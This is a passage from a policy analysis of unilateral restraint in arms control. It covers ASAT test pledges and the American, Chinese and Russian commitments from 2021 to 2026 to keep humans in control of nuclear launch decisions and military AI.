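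The United States gave up very little by promising not to destroy satellites in missile tests. According to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), the promise formalized a policy the country had implicitly followed since 2008, when it last destroyed a satellite with a missile. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States has an unusually strong interest in limiting debris because it depends heavily on satellites. China's 2007 test produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, most of which were still in orbit 18 years later.

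Canada joined the next month. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) put the total at 37 states in October 2023, and its *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, from about 2025, counts 37 countries besides the United States. The total makes the pledge look somewhat stronger than it is, because most of those countries are the 27 members of the European Union, which made a joint commitment that is not legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) reports that only four countries have ever tested such weapons against satellites. The three besides the United States (China, India and Russia) have not joined.

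The United States did gain diplomatically. Russia and China had long promoted a draft treaty on weapons in space. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, Washington opposed it without offering an alternative and was often on the defensive at the United Nations. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the American commitment, with Russia and China among the nine. But the wording left them room to object because, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, the United States could still develop anti-satellite missiles as long as it didn't destroy a satellite in testing them.

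Other countries can easily check compliance with the pledge, because ground radars track the debris from a test. No country conducted such a test in the three years after the announcement, but that is weak evidence that the pledge changed anyone's behavior. Four countries each destroyed a satellite this way from 2007 through 2021, a rate of about one test every four years. If tests occurred at random at that rate, three years would pass without one about 45 percent of the time, even with no pledge.

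### What separates the successes from the failures

The rival responded fastest in 1963 and 1991, when it wanted the same result for its own reasons. The rule proposed in 2022, by contrast, was most useful to the country proposing it. Xi and Putin probably also want humans to keep launch authority, since neither has an obvious wish to share control with a machine. There is much less reason to think that either wants to give up AI in missile warning, and almost no reason to think so for conventional targeting.

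The success of one-sided restraint seems to depend more on what a rival could gain by cheating in secret than on how easily its conduct can be observed. Observation helps, but Russia and China can watch for satellite debris and have still refused to join the US pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, while the 1991 withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons went ahead without inspections. A nuclear artillery shell kept back in 1991 added little to an arsenal of many thousands of warheads, whereas a hidden biological program gave the Soviet Union a weapon that the United States no longer had. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch resembles the promises of 1991, because a country would gain little from automating launch in secret. Limits on AI decision support are closer to the biological case. A laboratory that studies how to fool a missile-warning model might be protecting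 its own country's model or preparing to attack another's, much as a laboratory that grows anthrax may be making a vaccine or a weapon.

A rival also needs something comparable to give up. President Jimmy Carter wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, and sought other concessions from the Soviet Union because it had no such bomb to cancel. The Soviet Union proposed that both sides renounce the bomb, but the United States rejected this as inadequate. The United States and China could both set a minimum time for officers at their warning centers to review an alert. But the United States has no equivalent of Russia's Poseidon, so it would have to offer something different in exchange for limits on it.

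The test moratorium might have lasted longer if the militaries on both sides had found it acceptable. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty after the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. The equivalent for AI would be to keep developing and testing warning models on computers with no connection to the operational network. This would reassure American commanders and let the United States catch up quickly if a rival gained an edge. But it would also give Beijing and Moscow the same reason to doubt the United States that Alibek's colleagues found in American defensive research.

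States that haven't agreed to restraint can undo it, as France helped to do by testing nuclear weapons in 1960, during the US, British and Soviet testing moratorium. India, Pakistan and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, and a report that one of them had automated part of its command system could give Russia or China an excuse to abandon restraint. Commitments by states without nuclear weapons would do less to prevent this than the number of signatories might suggest, because those states have no nuclear command systems to limit.

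Osgood's rule for exploitation is also hard to apply here, because a government can push back against troops who cross a line but can't respond to a violation it doesn't know about. Twenty years passed between the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention and Yeltsin's admission that Moscow had violated it. A secret change to warning software could stay hidden just as long.

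## American commitments on AI and nuclear weapons, and the Chinese and Russian answers

In 2022, the United States promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, without waiting for Russia or China to do the same. China joined the United States in a narrower promise in November 2024. Russia has made no comparable public commitment. American restraint deserves credit for the Chinese statement only if it changed what Beijing was willing to say. The statement is also worth little if it leaves out the riskiest uses of AI.

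### The American promises

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use. That October, the US Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise, committing to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end nuclear use.

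The word "informing" makes these promises unusually broad. They cover the work of the officers who assess a missile warning and the advisers who brief the president, as well as the staff who send the order and the crews who launch the weapons. But the three governments did not specify which actions are critical or what the person in the loop has to do.

In October 2024 the Biden administration made the promise an instruction to government agencies, which a later president can withdraw. Its framework for AI in national security prohibited several uses of AI, including removing the human from those same critical actions.

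The United States was less consistent in what it asked other countries to endorse. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary principles open to any state. The original text included the 2022 commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the revised text of November 2023 left it out. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. Most of the endorsing states have no nuclear weapons, so the clause would have restricted very few of them. But removing it let China and Russia ignore the declaration without appearing to reject human control of nuclear weapons.

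Congress put part of the promise into law in December 2024, in the annual defense act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It covers the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

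Section 1638 covers less than the posture review. It protects human action after the president has decided, but does not restrict the software that shapes the decision. In the section, Congress also welcomed AI for early-warning networks and planning, while cautioning about exposing strategic systems to compromise. A single model could merge satellite and radar data, confirm an attack and recommend a response, and this would be consistent with Section 1638 as long as the president gave the order, the codes were genuine and crews carried it out. The section is only a statement of policy, with no penalty and no ban on spending.

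A stricter 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. Bills pending in 2026 include S. 4113 in the Senate and two that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Kelly's bills aim to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI, and to protect the skills of its people.

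| American text | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper with Britain and France, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Which actions are critical and how much the human must do |
| Nuclear posture review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for the same actions, to start or end nuclear use | The same questions |
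| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons | All nuclear uses of AI |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Weapon safeguards, validation of orders, and human action in carrying out the president's decision | Warning, planning and advice before the decision |

None of these texts bans AI from NC3. The United States has limited its use of AI in launch decisions but reserved the right to use it almost everywhere else, so an opponent who describes American policy as a general renunciation of nuclear AI misstates it.

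Section 1638 stays in force until Congress changes it, whereas a president can replace a posture review at will. The Trump administration published no new review in 2025 and did not explicitly withdraw the 2022 pledge. In a speech on 10 November 2026, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the general principle, speaking of keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". This is some evidence that the administration still accepts the pledge. But his statement does not renew the promise about informing a decision, which is the part most likely to conflict with STRATCOM's plans for AI in decision support.

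### China's replies, 2021 to 2025

China took a public position on military AI before the American pledge. In December 2021 it submitted a paper to a UN conference on conventional weapons, asking states to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner and to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. China did not specify whether these systems included nuclear weapons.

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the American pledge was more than a year old. They agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI, though press reports before the meeting had predicted a joint promise to keep AI out of nuclear command. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024.

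That same month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, made the request publicly, saying that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control over nuclear weapons and that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. Neither made one at the time. In July 2024 China suspended arms control consultations with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

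In September 2024 China declined to endorse a document that called, in almost exactly the American wording, for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The document came from the second conference on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), held in Seoul, and about 60 states endorsed it, including the United States. China had joined the modest call to action issued by the first conference, in The Hague in 2023. Its refusal in Seoul does not by itself show whether it objected to the nuclear clause, to something else in the document, or to a forum in which American allies were prominent.

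Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this. The two leaders also called for developing military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, the phrase used in China's 2021 paper.

The Lima statement is much narrower than the Seoul document. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform and execute that decision. China could put a machine-learning model between its early-warning satellites and the Central Military Commission without contradicting what Xi said in Lima. The United States could do the same, though it would have to consider its own broader pledge. The statement therefore shows that China accepts limits on AI in launch authority, but it is not evidence that China accepts them in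 warning or decision support.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control went back to the older phrase about keeping "relevant weapon systems" under human control rather than repeating the Lima wording. This isn't a withdrawal, since a nuclear missile is a weapon system and China has never disowned the joint statement. But if China had wanted to reinforce the nuclear pledge, it would probably have repeated it in its main arms control document of the decade.

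The three governments look more alike in their voting at the United Nations. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted, by a large majority, a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States, Russia and China did not vote for it. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so its failure to support the resolution does not mean that it rejects human control. The same caution applies to China. At the third REAIM conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, China and the United States declined to endorse the final document. Opponents of restraint can fairly cite China's refusal in Seoul, but after A Coruña they would have to say that the United States refused too.

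### The two summits of 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that he and Trump agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

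China and the United States disagree about whether their first AI dialogue has already happened. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said on 24 September that it had taken place during a round of trade consultations. American officials described the talks planned for November as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The difference is mostly a matter of labels, but it shows that the two governments are handling AI alongside trade. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade talks, lead the dialogue.

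Bessent suggested that future sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In his November speech he added the testing of advanced models before release. An understanding about human judgment could eventually extend to military systems. But finance and trade officials do not run missile-warning centers, and none of the topics Bessent listed would require either side to describe its nuclear command.

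The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States confirmed 27 November for the next session of their AI dialogue. It is not clear whether the session went ahead.

Separate talks before the Shenzhen summit came much closer to the subject. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that relies on the South China Morning Post, reports that American, Chinese and Russian teams spent weeks looking for possible compromises, mainly on AI in nuclear command and control. They discussed rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use. Russia was more cautious than the others about formal restrictions because they could limit its military freedom of action. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said only that "a broad range of issues is possible".

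Trump, Xi and Putin issued a Declaration toward Peace at their meeting on 19 November. The official text, in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has a preamble and four points: reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. AI does not appear in any of them. On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

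Other versions of the text share the omission. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, compared the versions from the White House and the two foreign ministries and found that they differed mainly in the order of the countries and leaders. The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) prints the same four points.

The declaration also says less about nuclear weapons than an earlier one. In January 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, issued a statement with the line about nuclear war, which Reagan used in 1984 and repeated in a joint statement with Gorbachev in 1985. According to the text in TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*, they also said that they would keep and strengthen national measures against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons, and that their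 weapons were not aimed at one another. They reaffirmed their obligation to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In 2026 the three leaders left out the commitment on unauthorized or unintended use, which would have been a natural place to add a sentence about AI.

Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the 2022 statement and suspended New START a year after that, so a longer text guarantees little. According to the Korea Times, Putin himself said that the new declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

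If the newspaper account is accurate, Moscow hesitated over the least demanding limit available, one on automated launch decisions. This is better evidence of Russian reluctance than any list of Russian AI projects. However, the account predates the summit and does not establish who removed AI from the agenda or whether the negotiators ran out of time, so the reason for the missing sentence remains unclear. According to the same account, Russia continued to exchange proposals, so its caution about a formal restriction was not a refusal to discuss one.

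### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described an understanding much wider in scope than the Lima statement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In a single sentence, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

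A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break a rule about any military decision, because a machine decides when to shoot, but it would probably be allowed under a rule about major actions. Both rules would forbid an automated nuclear launch, which is a major action by any standard. Neither would clearly limit a model that filters missile alerts, because its output is an assessment rather than an action.

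It isn't certain that China understood the agreement the same way. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". The Czech site Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Bessent did not indicate whether the two presidents would be satisfied if a commander approved a whole operation once, or whether the commander would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to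 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Lima statement is older and narrower, but it is still the firmer Chinese commitment because Beijing published it. The Shenzhen understanding does not define which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that unless governments define these decisions, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

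### Did American restraint bring about the Lima statement?

The order of events makes it plausible that American restraint helped secure China's promise. Washington made its own pledge in 2022 and asked China to match it in May 2024, and Xi agreed six months later. The request would have sounded insincere if Washington had kept the option of automated launch for itself. And because a joint statement requires both parties to accept the same words, China's promise could not have taken that form without some American commitment.

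Even so, Beijing may not have needed persuading about the substance. China had already called for human control over weapons seven months before the American, British and French working paper. Xi removes generals he distrusts, so he is unlikely to want a program that could launch missiles without him. The pledge therefore required China to give up almost nothing, and it made China look responsible.

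Russia heard the same American pledge and the same public request in May 2024, but it made no statement like the one in Lima. China itself did not match the pledge at the 2023 summit in California, although the pledge was already in place. The pledge may have contributed to the Lima statement, but it was not enough by itself.

One can put the question in numbers. Let *p₁* be the chance that China would make such a statement by the end of 2024 if the United States had made its pledge, and *p₀* the chance without the pledge. Assume that the pledge could not have made China less willing. Given that China did make the statement, the chance that the pledge made the difference is:

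(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Suppose Beijing had a 0.5 chance of making its statement after the American pledge (*p₁*). If it had a 0.4 chance of making the statement anyway (*p₀*), there is only a 20 percent chance that the pledge was responsible. If *p₀* was 0.1, the chance is 80 percent. These numbers are invented, and the public record is consistent with a wide range of values for *p₀*. Supporters and critics of restraint disagree largely about that value.

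China used the general phrase in both the 2021 paper and the 2025 white paper, though it could have singled out nuclear decisions on its own in either. It used the nuclear phrase only in a statement with the United States. This suggests that the nuclear wording came from Washington, which probably got China to be more specific about a principle of prudence in military AI that it already held.

If this is right, the Lima statement is stronger evidence for talking to China than for setting an example and waiting. The US pledge had stood for more than two years when China answered it, at a meeting between presidents that followed a request and a first round of AI talks. The statement is weak evidence that China would follow the United States in accepting a limit that required it to give up more. Two months before Lima, China declined to endorse a text that covered the use of AI to inform nuclear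 decisions.

The Shenzhen understanding supports the same conclusion, if Bessent described it accurately. The United States was showing little restraint in conventional AI at the time. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drones, and after the summit Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. Xi apparently accepted a principle of human involvement anyway, so American officials may not need to give up other military uses of AI to get China's agreement on this principle. A skeptic could conclude instead that both presidents agreed because the words were too vague to constrain either of them.

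### China's argument from its smaller arsenal

China usually refuses nuclear arms control on the grounds that its arsenal is small, a reason unrelated to AI. This is a reasonable argument against proportional cuts. If all three countries halved their usable stockpiles, China would fall from about 620 warheads to 310, while the United States would still have about 1,850 and Russia more than 2,000. China might need the weapons it gave up to be sure that some survived a first strike. The argument is weaker against a common ceiling. A limit of 1,550 warheads, the number in New START, would let China have two and a half times its present total. Beijing would only have to stay within that limit and let others count its warheads.

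A rule that people must decide on nuclear use doesn't limit warhead numbers, so it applies equally to a country with hundreds of warheads and one with thousands. China seems to accept that such a rule is separate from warhead limits, since it agreed to the Lima statement four months after suspending arms control consultations and while still refusing to negotiate over warheads. An American negotiator who made every AI proposal part of a three-way treaty on warheads would lose the advantage of keeping the two issues separate.

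Limits on AI in warning systems would again make arsenal size an issue. A small force depends more on concealment, so China could lose more than the United States by describing its sensors or letting foreigners inspect a command post. China also has more reason to want fast warning because fewer of its missiles could survive a surprise attack. If Washington proposed that both countries set a minimum time for human review of an alert, Beijing could argue that the same delay would put a larger share of its deterrent at risk. American second-strike forces could absorb the delay much more easily.

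### Has reported integration ever stopped a negotiation?

The recent breakdowns in arms control talks have explanations other than Russian and Chinese adoption of AI, which counts against the claim that such adoption makes talks futile. The United States halted its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. When Putin suspended New START a year later, he blamed American support for Ukraine, and Moscow afterwards rejected American proposals to discuss nuclear arms separately from the war. China cited Taiwan when it suspended talks in July 2024. When New START expired in February 2026, Trump wanted a new agreement that included China.

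No government that broke off or refused these talks gave a rival's use of AI in nuclear command as its reason. Stated reasons can be false, and a military that had just invested in automated warning might privately oppose a limit while its diplomats complained about Ukraine or Taiwan. But these disputes were serious enough to explain the breakdowns without AI, and each was clearly connected to the timing, as when China walked away after an arms sale.

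The talks before Shenzhen are the only known case in which a plan to use AI might have blocked an agreement. Russia could have resisted a limit because it wants to automate more of its nuclear command, but it could equally have done so because it dislikes any formal restriction while fighting in Ukraine or because it wanted something in return. To identify the reason, one would need to know whether Russia's stated objection was to human control of launch, to a definition that covered warning systems, or to signing anything at all. If Russia objected to limits on warning systems, that would still allow a declaration about launch decisions. An objection to human control of launch would be far more alarming and would contradict the better-documented account of Perimeter.

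Concern about AI has given the three governments something to discuss. According to Fakti.bg, the negotiating teams dropped Ukraine and the denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula as topics and focused on AI in nuclear command. They evidently thought they were more likely to reach a compromise on AI than on the older disputes, even though all three militaries were reportedly adopting the technology.
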